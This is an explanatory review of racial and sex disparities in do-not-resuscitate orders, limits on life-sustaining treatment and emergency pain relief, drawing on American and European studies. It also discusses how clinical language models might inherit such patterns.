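# Racial and gender disparities in do-not-resuscitate orders and treatment, and whether language models inherit them

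## DNR orders, disparities and what inheriting them would mean

A do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order is a written instruction not to attempt resuscitation if a patient's heart or breathing stops. Patients of different races and sexes receive DNR orders, pain relief, heart treatment and hospice care at different rates. Researchers dispute the reasons. The differences may come partly from what patients want, how ill they are, and how doctors judge and talk to them.

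Language models are relevant to the dispute because they learn from text, including some that records these decisions. A model that predicts or advises about care may repeat the differences in its training text, show no such differences, or reverse them. Which of these it does is a separate question from whether the original differences harmed patients.

### Resuscitation and how often it works

Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) combines hard, repeated chest compressions with electric shocks, artificial ventilation and injected drugs. Doctors introduced it in the 1960s for people whose hearts had stopped suddenly, usually in a heart attack, and who were otherwise likely to recover well. CPR is still most likely to succeed in these cases, according to the British Medical Association's *Decisions relating to cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (2016), guidance it wrote with the Resuscitation Council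 and the Royal College of Nursing. As equipment spread, teams also began using CPR on people dying of other illnesses, for whom a stopped heart is the last stage of the illness. DNR orders were a response to this wider use.

Most resuscitation attempts fail. The American Heart Association (2025) reports that about 23.6% of adults whose hearts stop in hospital survive to discharge, compared with 10.5% of those whose hearts stop elsewhere. *Epidemiology of cardiac arrest Guidelines* (Smith, Skellett and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar British figure of 25.8% for hospital arrests in 2023–24. Teams restored circulation for more than twenty minutes in 52.1% of these cases, so about half of the patients they revived died before going home. Survival varied widely with the heart's rhythm, from 52.9% when a shock could correct it to 11.5% when the heart showed no electrical activity.

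*Impact of Hospital Volume on In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Mortality* shows American survival rates rising from 13.7% in 2000 to 26.7% in 2019, then falling to 21% in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. A doctor who still relied on the 2000 rate would badly underestimate a patient's chances today.

Survival to discharge is a crude measure. Smith and colleagues point out that Britain does not routinely collect information on survivors' brain function or quality of life. The figures also cover only people who received CPR. Many of the sickest patients have DNR orders and are not counted, so the success rate would probably be lower if everyone received CPR.

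### What an order covers

Formally, a DNR order covers only CPR. The NHS's public information page *Do not attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (DNACPR) decisions*, which uses the British name for the order, states that patients will still receive all other appropriate care. The American Medical Association's *Orders not to attempt resuscitation (DNAR)* treats antibiotics, dialysis and symptom relief as separate decisions, each of which should follow the patient's wishes. An order may not even determine what happens in every cardiac arrest. If a patient with an order chokes or their breathing tube slips out of place, British Medical Association guidance allows staff to treat the cause, because the order was not written with that event in mind.

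In practice, clinicians sometimes took a DNR order as permission to withhold other treatments, according to *Do-Not-Resuscitate Orders and Medical Futility* (2000), a National Center for Ethics report for the American veterans' hospitals. The report noted that patients with DNR orders were less likely to receive other kinds of life-sustaining care, although nearly half of hospital patients with these orders survived to discharge. *Code status orders in hospitalized patients with COVID-19* (Comer, Fettig and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 1,375 admissions at two hospitals in the American Midwest. Of the 258 patients with an order against resuscitation, intubation or both, 39.5% left hospital alive. For patients like these, the possibility that staff will withhold other treatment is a greater danger than forgoing CPR.

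The DNR order is one entry under "code status", the part of the hospital record that states which life-saving measures a patient should receive. "Full code" means all of them. "Do not intubate" (DNI) rules out a breathing tube, and a patient may have a DNI order, a DNR order or both. "Comfort measures only" means that staff treat pain and distress but no longer try to prolong life. The EMSC Improvement Center, an American body for children's emergency care, also lists an intermediate level at which patients receive only the treatments they have selected. Researchers often merge some of these categories, as Comer and colleagues did with DNR and DNI, so two studies of "DNR orders" may cover different sets of orders.

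"Full code" is the most ambiguous entry, because databases use it both when a patient has deliberately chosen resuscitation and when nobody has discussed it. In American hospitals it is the default unless someone changes it. Patients do sometimes ask for all possible treatment. More commonly, Georgiou and Georgiou (2019) observe in *A critical review of the factors leading to cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, neither the patient nor the family has asked for CPR, and doctors presume that the patient would want it.

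### Who decides

In the United States, patients in principle decide whether to have a DNR order. Under the American Medical Association's ethics code, the doctor should describe CPR candidly, explain its likely benefit for that patient and find out what the patient wants before writing an order. If the patient cannot say, the doctor turns to a surrogate, usually a relative, who should choose what the patient would have chosen.

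It is less clear when American doctors may act without consent. Georgiou and Georgiou write that either state law forbids unilateral DNR orders or hospital policy fails to enforce them. Yet the American Medical Association's *DNR orders in a public health crisis* interprets another part of the code as letting doctors withhold CPR without consent, even in ordinary times, when they cannot reasonably expect it to help. Professional ethics thus permits something that local rules may forbid, and those rules vary. A 2017 Texas law requires written consent for an in-hospital DNR order, or spoken consent before two witnesses. *The Role of Policy and Law in Shaping the Ethics and Quality* calls unilateral orders rare and reports a complaint that the law encourages a "culture of full code", in which cautious doctors resuscitate patients whether or not it benefits them. *US State Statutes Addressing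 Unilateral Clinician Decisions About Life-Sustaining Treatment* notes that when clinicians do refuse such treatment unilaterally, they disproportionately refuse it to vulnerable groups.

The American Heart Association's *Part 3* (2025), the ethics chapter of its resuscitation guidelines, describes a middle course called informed nondissent. When a patient is extremely unlikely to benefit from CPR, the doctor tells relatives that the team will not attempt it unless the family objects. This spares relatives the guilt of having chosen, but it works only if they understand what they have been told and feel able to say no to a doctor.

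In Britain a doctor can enter a do-not-resuscitate order over the patient's objection. According to the NHS, patients have a legal right to be informed and involved, but not to demand CPR. Doctors must tell the patient about the order unless they think that doing so would cause physical or psychological harm, and a patient who disagrees can ask for a second opinion. If a patient cannot decide, relatives can give their views but cannot make the decision unless they hold a legal power to do so, and even then they cannot insist on CPR. Patients have a right to refuse CPR, and can make the refusal legally binding by writing an advance decision, which is separate from the DNACPR form. Where CPR might succeed, the British Medical Association wants a presumption in favour of involving the patient. That guidance dates from 2016, and Resuscitation Council UK lists it as under review.

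The same gap in DNR order rates therefore suggests different causes in the two countries. One would first suspect the doctor's judgement of who would benefit in Britain, and the conversation with the patient in America, including whether it happened, what the doctor said and how the patient understood it. The countries differ less in practice than in law, though, because, as the American Heart Association warns, wording, defaults and the order in which a doctor presents the options can all sway the patient's choice.

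### Two opposite ways to harm a patient

A DNR order can be written too soon. *Race and Ethnicity and Early Do Not Attempt Resuscitation Orders* (Raymond-King, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined registry data on 93,843 American adults whom hospital teams had revived after a cardiac arrest between 2018 and 2023. Within 12 hours, 23.8% had a DNR order, and another 11.8% had one by 72 hours. Guidelines advise waiting at least 72 hours before predicting how well the brain will recover. Some of these early orders surely reflect wishes the patient had already expressed, or a hopeless underlying disease. But earlier research cited in the paper found orders written within a day even for patients with the best outlook, and an early order may lead staff to limit intensive care for someone who could have lived.

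These errors are hard to detect afterwards. If doctors expect a certain sort of patient to die and scale back treatment, the patient's death appears to confirm their prediction. The American Heart Association calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy and gives the example of infants born at the edge of viability, whose prognosis changed once attitudes and treatments did. A model that learns survival odds from such records learns the effect of the doctors' pessimism along with the effect of the disease.

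The opposite harm comes from a missing order. CPR can break ribs and puncture lungs. The British Medical Association says that for someone already dying, it may mean violent treatment in the last minutes of life, or a brief recovery followed by more suffering from the same illness. Even a clear refusal does not always prevent this. *Unwanted cardiopulmonary resuscitation against patients' "Do Not Attempt Resuscitation" orders*, a review of Japanese practice, describes a study of 270 cases with a known order. In only 15 of them was the document at hand when the heart stopped. American ambulance crews have also given full CPR to patients with orders because the family objected or the paperwork surfaced too late.

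A difference in DNR rates between two groups does not by itself show whether patients are getting CPR they don't want or DNR orders they don't want. Suppose that 30 of every 100 patients in one group have DNR orders, and 20 of every 100 in another. If 30 in each group would have refused CPR, at least ten people in the second group face treatment they do not want. If only 20 in each would have refused it, at least ten people in the first group have orders they should not have. Equal rates would not show that the care was right either, since the orders could be on the wrong patients.

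### Difference and disparity

A difference is any gap between groups, whatever the cause. A disparity is a difference in care that medical need and informed preference do not explain. If one group has fewer DNR orders because its members are younger, the gap is a difference but not a disparity. It would be a disparity if the group had fewer orders because doctors never raised the subject with its members.

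Studies usually report the gap as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not. In the example above, the odds of an order are 20 to 80 (0.25) in one group and 30 to 70 (about 0.43) in the other, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 0.58. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. For common events, the odds ratio makes a gap look larger than a comparison of rates does. Here the ratio of the rates, 20% to 30%, is about 0.67. Researchers also adjust the odds ratio to estimate what it would be if the groups were alike in age, illness and other recorded traits. In Raymond-King and colleagues' study, the adjusted odds ratio for an order within 72 hours was 0.73 for Black patients compared with White patients.

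Adjustment cannot establish whether a difference is a disparity, because both parts of the definition, medical need and patient preference, are hard to measure. Patients who had poor access to care for years tend to arrive sicker, as the American Heart Association stresses, so adjusting for severity treats the result of an earlier injustice as a neutral medical fact. Preference is even harder to measure, because the registry doesn't record how patients, families and doctors reached their decisions. Raymond-King and colleagues suggest that culture, religion and mistrust of the health system all contribute to the lower rate among Black patients. Hospitals should simply respect a preference based on religious conviction. A patient who declines an order for fear of neglect also has a preference, but it may be well informed, given the evidence that orders sometimes reduce other care, and the fault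 then lies in the treatment the patient has good reason to expect from the hospital.

### Clinical notes and the models that learn from text

Clinical notes are the free text that doctors and nurses write in a patient's record, including the history, examination, plan and conversations with family. They often contain details that coded fields leave out, such as why a patient is still full code. They also contain the writer's impressions of the patient. Privacy rules keep most notes inside hospitals, so much research relies on MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified intensive-care records from one Boston hospital, with about two million notes from 2001 to 2012. What researchers know about models trained on notes therefore depends disproportionately on one hospital's habits from well over a decade ago.

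A masked language model learns by predicting words that the training software has hidden in a passage. It uses the text on both sides of each gap to assign a probability to every word that might fit. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best-known example. Several research groups have trained BERT further on clinical notes, producing models such as Clinical BERT. These models do not converse, so a researcher either reads the probabilities directly, for instance to see whether "DNR" elsewhere in a sentence gives "woman" a higher probability than "man", or adds a component that turns the text of a note into a prediction such as the risk of death.

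Developers train chat models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, first to predict the next word in a large body of text, then to give useful answers and avoid harmful ones, including racial stereotypes. Because hospital notes are confidential, most of what these models learn about DNR orders probably comes from textbooks, guidelines, news stories and research papers, including papers about disparities. The later training may weaken any pattern learned from this text or overcorrect for it. Findings about a model trained on Boston hospital notes therefore may not apply to chat models.

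### Three things "inherit" can mean

People who say that a model has inherited a disparity may mean that it associates a group with an order or a condition. For example, a masked model might give "Black" a higher probability in a sentence about a patient who is full code than in the same sentence about a patient with a DNR order. This association may accurately reflect the training notes, and it harms nobody until some use of the model depends on it.

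They may instead mean that the model predicts less accurately for one group. Suppose a hospital uses a model to find patients who are likely to die within months, so that someone can ask them about their wishes, and the model misses a larger share of the women than of the men. This could happen without any stereotype about women, simply because their notes were less detailed or the model was trained on fewer examples of them. Several formulas can measure such gaps, and they can give conflicting results.

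Or they may mean that the model recommends different care for the same case. To test this, a researcher gives a chat model a description of a patient, changes only the stated race or sex, and checks whether the advice changes. This sense is closest to what people ordinarily call discrimination. Identity carries some information, since groups differ in their average wishes, but that is a weak defence of the model. A group average is a poor substitute for asking the patient, and British guidance requires doctors to decide about each person individually.

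A model can show any one of these without the others. A chat model may complete sentences in stereotyped ways and still give identical advice for matched patients. A model that never sees a patient's race can still be less accurate for Black patients. A model that predicts future DNR orders equally well for every group may be the most awkward case, because if the old orders contained a disparity, accurate predictions will contain it too. Those predictions begin to affect care once a hospital uses them to choose which patients a doctor should talk to first.

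## Hospital records of DNR orders by race and sex

The most detailed recent evidence on race comes from Raymond-King and colleagues' study of 93,843 people whom hospital teams had revived after a cardiac arrest. The data came from an American Heart Association registry that collects records from more than 350 hospitals. Within 12 hours of revival, 25.3% of White patients had a DNR order, compared with 21.4% of Black patients and 22.2% of Hispanic patients.

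Among Black patients, 21.4% had a DNR order this early, compared with 25.3% of White patients, so a Black patient was about 15% less likely to have one (a ratio of 0.85). The paper's unadjusted ratio of 0.80 is an odds ratio, calculated by dividing the odds for Black patients (21.4 to 78.6, or 0.272) by the odds for White patients (25.3 to 74.7, or 0.339).

After adjusting for age, illness, the circumstances of the arrest and the hospital, Raymond-King and colleagues put the ratio at 0.74 for Black patients and 0.90 for Hispanic patients. Adjustment widened the gap for Black patients. They were younger than White patients (19.5% were under 50, compared with 12.0%), which by itself would lead to fewer orders, but they were also sicker, and doctors usually write more orders for sicker patients. Just over half of Black patients had poor kidney function, compared with a third of White patients,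 and fewer had a heart rhythm that a shock can correct. American Indian and Alaska Native patients also had fewer early orders (0.78). Asian and Pacific Islander patients showed no clear difference from White patients, but the registry held only 764 Asian and 447 Pacific Islander cases.

Some of the gap arose because Black patients tended to receive orders later. At 72 hours, 37.4% of White patients and 32.7% of Black patients had a DNR order. Another 13.6% of White patients and 15.3% of Black patients received one later in their hospital stay, bringing the totals to 51.0% and 48.0%. The raw gap narrowed from 4.7 percentage points to 3.0.

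It is unclear whether the later orders were worse for Black patients. By the 72-hour guideline, White patients were at greater risk of a premature order. The guideline seems to have had little effect on practice. In the same registry, 22.5% of patients had an order within 12 hours in 2006–2012, and 23.8% did in 2018–2023. The study excludes anyone who already had an order when their heart stopped. Since White patients are more likely to have decided in advance, the gap may well be wider among all hospital patients than among these survivors.

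### Survival after an early order

Of the White patients, 39.0% left the hospital alive, compared with 33.7% of Black and 34.5% of Hispanic patients. Among patients with a DNR order within 72 hours, however, Black and White patients had almost the same odds of survival (adjusted odds ratio 0.98). Raymond-King and colleagues conclude that early orders alone probably do not cause the overall survival gap. The direction of the gap supports this conclusion. If early orders reduced survival, they should have reduced it more among White patients than Black patients, yet White patients survived more often.

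The comparison among patients with early orders is weaker evidence than it looks, because patients do not receive early orders at random. Suppose that Black families agreed to an order only when the case was hopeless, while White families agreed somewhat sooner. The Black patients with orders would then be sicker than the White patients in ways the registry does not record, and equal survival would mean that they had done better than expected. The bias could also run in the opposite direction. Since everyone in this group had an order, the comparison also cannot show how orders affected patients. That would require comparing similar patients with and without orders.

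For Hispanic patients with early orders, the odds ratio for survival was 0.82 (confidence interval 0.67 to 1.00), which is compatible with anything from no difference to odds a third lower. The paper gives survival counts only for the whole cohort, so readers cannot work out how many patients with early orders survived.

### Three decades of American records

Two studies from the 1990s found fewer DNR orders for Black patients than for White patients. *Epidemiology of do-not-resuscitate orders* (Wenger et al., 1995) also found more orders for women than for men. *Racial variation in the use of do-not-resuscitate orders* (Shepardson et al., 1999) covered 90,821 admissions.

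The racial difference in DNR orders exists before people reach a hospital ward. *Racial and state differences in the designation of advance directives* (2001) covered about 400,000 nursing home residents in California, Massachusetts, New York and Ohio. The odds of having a DNR order were 2.4 to 3.3 times as high for White residents as for non-white residents, depending on the state. *Epidemiology of Advance Directives in Extended Care Facility Patients* (Wall, Hiestand and Caterino, 2015) covered 754 people sent from care facilities to an emergency department. Its abstract appears to give orders as shares of the whole sample. When recalculated within each group, the figures are about 19% of White and 11% of non-white patients. The study was small and did not adjust these figures for age or illness, so they show only that many patients already have a DNR order when they arrive.

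*Factors Associated with Do Not Resuscitate Status and Palliative Care* (Rachoin, Debski and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest recent count, using 23.4 million records from a national sample of American hospital stays between 2016 and 2019. According to its table, about 4.0% of Black and 8.4% of White patients had a DNR order, a raw odds ratio of roughly 0.45. Adjusting for age, insurance and diagnosis brought the ratio to 0.72. Unlike in the cardiac arrest registry, adjustment shrank the gap considerably. People come into hospital for everything from minor surgery to terminal cancer, so age and diagnosis account for much of who has an order. Over the four years, the share with an order rose among White, Hispanic and Asian patients but not among Black patients.

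Rachoin and colleagues say they included only patients with one of a dozen serious conditions, but those diagnoses add up to fewer than 10 million records, so the analysis most likely covers nearly all adult admissions. That would not make the ratio wrong, but the ratio would describe hospital patients in general rather than the dying. The records also identify DNR orders by billing code and do not show when a doctor wrote them.

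### How DNR orders can reverse a comparison of death rates

*Adjustment for do-not-resuscitate orders* (Bardach, Zhao and colleagues, 2005) examined 327,890 admissions to California hospitals in 1999 for conditions such as stroke, heart failure and pneumonia. Doctors wrote a DNR order within 24 hours of admission in 7.7% of cases. After adjustment for age, diagnosis, other illnesses and type of insurance, the odds of having an order were 1.75 times as high for white patients as for all other patients. Patients with an order had seven times the odds of dying in hospital, so orders matter even to researchers who are not studying them.

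In Bardach and colleagues' analysis, White patients appeared slightly more likely to die than minority patients without adjustment for DNR orders (1.09) and slightly less likely with it (0.94).

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 White patients and 500 of 10,000 minority patients have DNR orders. Among White patients, 20% of those with orders die, as do 2% of those without. The death rates for minority patients are slightly higher, at 22% and 2.2%. In total, 380 White patients die (200 with orders and 180 without), compared with 319 minority patients (110 with orders and 209 without). Fewer minority patients die overall, despite their higher death rates both with and without an order, because fewer of them are in the high-risk group with orders.

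The choice between these results depends on what a DNR order does. If it only identifies people who were already dying or who wanted less treatment, adjusting for it is right and 0.94 is the better figure. But staff sometimes withhold other care from patients with orders. In that case, some White patients died because they had orders, and adjusting for orders hides a cause of death. Bardach and colleagues could not separate these possibilities with the records they had, and a prediction model trained on such records would have the same limitation.

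A group may receive fewer DNR orders overall even if doctors more readily judge CPR futile for those of its members who do receive one. *Use of the Medical Futility Rationale in Do-Not-Attempt-Resuscitation Orders*, from the mid-1990s, looked at how junior hospital doctors justified the orders they wrote. They had 2.7 times the odds of calling CPR futile on grounds of survival when the patient was not White, even after the researchers adjusted for organ failure and the doctors' own estimates of survival. The confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 6.3, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. The doctors also applied the term loosely. For 32% of the patients for whom they called CPR futile on these grounds, they had put survival at 5% or more, and one estimate was as high as 75%.

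### Differences between hospitals

Black patients could have fewer DNR orders than White patients even if every doctor treated both groups alike. This would happen if Black patients tended to use hospitals that write few orders for anyone. Retraining doctors not to discriminate would not reduce such a gap.

ACP Hospitalist's *Do-not-attempt-resuscitation order rates compared for heart failure, other hospital conditions* (2022) describes an analysis of about a million admissions at 472 California hospitals between 2010 and 2016. DNR order rates varied substantially between hospitals. The researchers sorted the hospitals into fifths by their share of Black patients, and those with higher shares had lower rates for heart failure and chronic lung disease. The article mentions no such pattern for heart attacks or pneumonia, so a general reluctance to write DNR orders at some hospitals can't fully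 explain the difference.

An older study, *Factors Associated with Do-Not-Resuscitate Orders*, found large differences in practice between hospitals and between medical specialties, even after adjusting for patients' prognosis, preferences and other traits. Doctors wrote orders sooner for people over 75, regardless of their prognosis. Practice also changed within months at the two Midwestern hospitals that Comer and colleagues studied, where 21.0% of COVID-19 patients had an order against resuscitation or intubation between March and June 2020, but only 12.7% did between July and October. The patients were about equally ill in both periods. The researchers suspect that early fears about equipment shortages and infection played a part.

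Differences between hospitals cannot explain the whole disparity, however. Raymond-King and colleagues included the hospital in their model, so their ratio of 0.74 largely reflects differences among patients in the same hospital.

*Disparities in end-of-life care for minoritized racial and ethnic patients* (2024) examined 143,713 hospital stays that ended in death at 188 hospitals in New York State between 2016 and 2018. Black patients had slightly lower odds of a DNR order than White patients (odds ratio 0.91), and Hispanic patients had slightly higher odds (1.07). In hospitals that serve many Black patients, the odds ratio for Black patients was 0.80, a larger gap than the state average, even though staff there might be expected to have the most practice talking to Black families about dying.

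### Studies of patients who died

The New York ratio of 0.91 is much closer to 1 than the ratio of 0.72 for hospital patients nationally. One likely reason is that everyone in the New York study died. As death approaches, staff write DNR orders for most patients who don't yet have one, which shrinks earlier differences.

DNR decisions can come only hours before death. *Examining the Role of Race in End-of-Life Care* (Siddiqui, Bouhassira and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 1,259 deaths among intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the hospital whose older records make up MIMIC-III. Only 8.4% of these patients were still full code when they died. The median time from a DNR decision to death was 7.9 hours for White patients and 10.3 hours for Black patients. Orders written this late are weak evidence of which patients had a say in their care a week earlier.

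Of the White patients who died, 74% were on comfort measures only, compared with 66% of Black patients. Siddiqui and colleagues report no statistically significant difference after adjusting for age and severity (odds ratio 0.89), but the confidence interval, 0.72 to 1.10, is consistent with a moderate gap as well as with none. The hospital also did not know the race of 22.7% of the patients who died, about twice the share among those who survived. Staff searched 258 charts by hand for the missing information and could identify the patient's race in only 14% of them. This much missing data could bias the comparison in either direction.

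Barnato, Johnson and colleagues, in *Advance Care Planning and Treatment Intensity Before Death*, studied 7,997 patients whom one national group of doctors treated at 135 community hospitals between March and June 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and the hospital, 13% of White patients had a DNR order, compared with 8% of Hispanic and 7% of Black patients. Yet doctors billed for a conversation about future care with 11% or 12% of patients in each group. The gap in these hospitals therefore does not seem to have arisen because doctors failed to raise the subject with minority patients. The medical group had been encouraging such conversations since 2017, though, so other hospitals may have done worse. The bills also show only that a conversation took place, not how the doctor put the question.

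Barnato and colleagues also classified deaths by whether the patient had a DNR order and had been put on a ventilator. Among patients who died, 39% of White patients had an order and were never ventilated, compared with 17% of Hispanic and 18% of Black patients. Hispanic patients most often died after going on a ventilator and then receiving an order (43%). Black patients most often died on a ventilator with no order (36%, compared with 21% of White patients). Adjusted death rates in hospital were similar for Black and White patients. Either the more intensive treatment brought Black patients no benefit, or they were sicker to begin with and the treatment saved some of them. Barnato and colleagues could not tell which because they had no vital signs, laboratory results or measures of organ failure.

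### Null and contrary results

Comer and colleagues' figures suggest that Black patients had lower odds of a DNR order than White patients, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.64 and a confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.98. The study is sometimes read as a null result because the paper names only age and the phase of the pandemic as predictors of an order. The confidence interval excludes 1, which normally means a result is statistically significant, but the table gives a p-value of 0.066, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The paper does not explain this inconsistency. The estimate has the same direction as the one from Barnato and colleagues, but it is imprecise because only 258 patients in the study had orders.

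The result for Hispanic patients in the same two hospitals is a better counterexample. Only 9.4% of them had an order, compared with 22.4% of other patients, but after adjustment their odds of having one were, if anything, higher (odds ratio 1.42, with a very wide interval from 0.67 to 3.00). Their lower raw rate is partly due to their being younger. Together with the ratio of 1.07 in New York, this result suggests that no single pattern holds for Hispanic patients. Raymond-King and colleagues also describe the earlier research on this group as conflicting.

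Open disputes over CPR provide a more direct test. Relias Media's *Study: Physician CPR policy not disproportionately applied* reports on a hospital that, from 2007, let doctors decline to offer CPR in some circumstances after an ethics committee had reviewed the case. Among 134 disagreements up to 2013, the committee's advice not to offer CPR was not associated with the patient's race, age or ability to function. In about a quarter of the cases, the committee sided against the doctors and recommended offering CPR. These results are reassuring about the committee, but the sample is small and includes only disputes that reached it. If doctors had challenged the wishes of Black families more often, the committee would have heard a disproportionate number of their cases, even if it judged each one fairly.

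### Women and men

Bardach and colleagues found that women's odds of an early DNR order were 1.19 times men's. Most large studies of general hospital or intensive-care patients also show more orders among women, but age affects the comparison. In Rachoin and colleagues' national sample, about 7.0% of women and 7.2% of men had an order, but after adjustment men's odds were 0.89 times women's. The raw figures are probably misleading because many women in hospital are young and there to give birth. Among older patients, age could distort the figures in the other direction, since women live longer and the oldest patients have the most orders.

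Two European registries give more detail, although they count limits on any life-sustaining treatment, not just CPR. Amacher, Gebert and colleagues (2026), in *Timing matters*, analysed 654,660 stays in Swiss intensive-care units. On admission, 12.0% of women and 8.6% of men had a limit on their treatment. Women's odds of having a limit were about 1.45 times men's, or 1.26 times after adjustment for age, severity, diagnosis and type of hospital. During the stay, doctors introduced limits for 5.5% of each sex. The difference on admission was largest for injuries (odds ratio 1.45) and heart and circulatory conditions (1.40), and there was no clear difference for metabolic illness.

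One explanation is that doctors know least about patients on arrival, and so rely more on assumptions about who will recover. Another is that more women have already said what they want before they arrive. The Swiss registry gives the second explanation some support, because limits on women's treatment were more often attributed to the patient's wishes, and limits on men's to a doctor's judgement. But the registry groups together all limits set by the time of admission, whether a patient wrote the instructions years earlier or an emergency doctor made the decision an hour before, so Amacher and colleagues cannot tell how much of the difference came from each.

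The pattern is similar in Sweden. In *Sex differences in limitations of life-sustaining treatment in the intensive care unit*, Hägglöf, Eriksson and colleagues (2026) followed 111,354 patients and found limits on life-sustaining treatment for 25.3% of women and 23.8% of men. The odds ratio rose from 1.08 to 1.21 after they adjusted for age and severity, because the women were on average slightly less ill. Based on their counts, about 1.1 percentage points of the raw 1.5-point gap came from limits that were in place before the patient reached intensive care, much as in Switzerland. Among patients who arrived without limits, women's were set sooner, after a median of 9.9 hours compared with 13.6 for men.

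In Sweden the responsible doctor decides whether to limit treatment, after consulting at least one other health professional. Among patients whose limits began in intensive care, doctors recorded the patient's own choice as a reason for 7.8% of women and 5.9% of men, and recorded consulting 13.3% of women and 11.8% of men. These differences favour women but are small, and about seven in eight patients of either sex had no record of being consulted. Doctors withheld CPR from nearly all of these patients, at the same rate for both sexes, but withheld a breathing machine from more women (47.3%) than men (42.6%).

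Hägglöf and colleagues leave open whether the difference in treatment limits harmed women or men. Among patients who died within 30 days, 74.0% of women and 69.8% of men had a limit. Men with limits were also sicker than women with limits and died sooner. The researchers worry that doctors may be subjecting some men to intensive treatment that cannot help them. However, 38% of the women with limits were still alive after 30 days, and the registry cannot show how many of them would have benefited from more treatment.

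### Sex and early orders after cardiac arrest

A false assumption about recovery would do the most damage in early decisions after a cardiac arrest, but there is little evidence on how these decisions differ by sex. Amacher and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that women are at particular risk of having life support withdrawn within 72 hours, before doctors can reliably judge the brain's recovery. Raymond-King and colleagues had data on the sex of every patient in their cohort but did not compare orders for women and men or list sex among their adjustments. This may slightly affect their results on race, since 45.4% of the Black patients were women, compared with 38.2% of the White patients. If women do receive more orders, adjusting for sex would slightly widen the racial gap.

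*Association of gender to outcome after out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* used an international registry and found that, among 864 patients who died in hospital, 76% of women and 76% of men had a DNR order. Doctors had withdrawn life support before death from 81% of the women and 76% of the men, a difference that could easily be chance. These figures have the same weakness as the New York and Boston ones, because they cover only people who died and count orders from any point in the stay. They could look much like this even if doctors withdrew treatment too soon from more women, since women who died because of early withdrawal would be counted together with men who died later despite full treatment.

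### Withdrawal of life support after brain injury

For patients with severe brain injuries, the usual decision is whether to stop treatment already under way, such as a ventilator, expecting that the patient will die. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* (Abboud, Jutras and colleagues, 2026) covers 81 papers on these decisions. Age was the most consistent predictor, and each extra year typically added 2–6% to the risk of withdrawal.

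Sex did not consistently predict withdrawal of treatment. Of the 20 papers that analysed it, eight found no association, seven found more withdrawal for women and five found less. The effects in the largest studies were small. Among patients with bleeding around the brain, women had 1.2 times the odds of withdrawal that men had. In a large study of head injuries, the ratio was 0.91. The head injury result seems to conflict with the Swiss registry, in which injured women clearly had more treatment limits than injured men. Both may be right, because the Swiss figure covers limits set at admission, while the head injury study covers stopping treatment later. This fits the finding by Amacher and colleagues that, among patients with limits, men more often had treatment withdrawn while women more often had a ceiling set in advance.

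In *Limitation of life sustaining measures in neurocritical care*, a study of patients with brain conditions whose doctors had limited their treatment, withdrawal of treatment was more common among women (57.5%) than men (45.1%). The women were four years older on average, and they were more likely to have written an advance directive (47.1% compared with 33.5%) and to have no partner (43.8% compared with 25.8%). Any of these differences could affect the decision, but of the three, most hospital databases record only age.

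The papers on race agree much more closely. Abboud and colleagues found 25 that analysed it, and most reported that treatment was withdrawn more often or earlier for White patients. In one study of bleeding around the brain, the odds of withdrawal were 30% lower for Black patients and 60% lower for Hispanic patients than for White patients. Two papers found no association. Counting papers gives a small study as much weight as a large one, so it cannot provide an average effect. Because 23 of the 25 papers came from the United States, their agreement is good evidence about American hospitals but very little evidence about hospitals elsewhere.

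### The missing figures for England

England has no comparable evidence on race. Early in the pandemic, families and charities complained that doctors were writing DNR orders without talking to the people concerned. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates English hospitals and care homes, reviewed these decisions in 2021. Care providers reported more than 500 orders made since March 2020 that had not been agreed with the patient, a relative or a carer. The regulator also criticised poor record keeping and a lack of scrutiny.

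Those findings are about consent and do not show whether any ethnic group was worse affected. England publishes no regular national count of DNR orders by ethnic group, so researchers cannot yet repeat the American analyses nationally, though a hospital could compare its own patients. American ratios are a poor substitute for English data because English doctors can write an order over a patient's objection, so reluctance among minority patients to accept orders might have less effect on the numbers.

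### What the records leave out

Almost all of these databases record that an order exists, and some record when a doctor wrote it. They rarely record who first raised the subject, so an order that a daughter requested looks the same as one that a doctor pressed her to accept. The Swedish registry goes further than most by recording whether doctors consulted the patient, but not whether the patient was conscious enough to answer. Its records therefore don't distinguish patients who couldn't be consulted from those who could have been but weren't.

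It is even harder to tell what the patient wanted. Even when a registry has a field for the reason behind a DNR order, the medical team fills it in. Amacher and colleagues warn that the entry gives only the main reason for a decision influenced by the patient's wishes, relatives and medical advice together. A patient who accepts a doctor's pessimistic prognosis may be recorded as having chosen the order.

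Illness that the codes miss could bias the results in either direction. If Black patients with COVID-19 were sicker on arrival than their listed conditions suggested, they should have had more orders, and the real shortfall was larger than the 13% and 7% that Barnato and colleagues reported. If White patients were frailer than their age and diagnoses implied, it was smaller. For women, better data would probably narrow the gap, because frailty is more common among women than men and is a good reason to limit treatment, but neither the Swiss nor the Swedish registry measures it. Amacher and colleagues adjusted for whether patients had come from a nursing home, as a rough substitute for frailty, and their results did not change. But only about 3% of the patients whose treatment was limited on admission had come from one, so the substitute would have missed most frail people living at home.

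## Records of access to pain relief, heart treatment and hospice

Whether a missing DNR order harmed a patient depends on what the patient wanted. Pain relief for a broken leg and treatment to reopen a blocked heart artery are easier to judge, because most people want them. If one group receives less of either at the same level of need, a disparity is the most likely explanation. Hospice is more like a DNR order, since some patients and families refuse it for their own reasons.

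### Pain relief by race

Thompson, Stathi and colleagues (2023), in *Trends in racial inequalities in the administration of opioid and non-opioid pain*, analysed 203,854 visits for pain from a yearly national sample of American emergency departments. Between 1999 and 2020, clinicians prescribed opioids, the class of strong painkillers that includes morphine, at 40% of visits by White patients and 32% of visits by Black patients. Black patients were also 25% more likely to receive only non-opioid painkillers. Adjusting for insurance, region and the type and severity of pain made little difference. The gap did not meaningfully narrow over the period.

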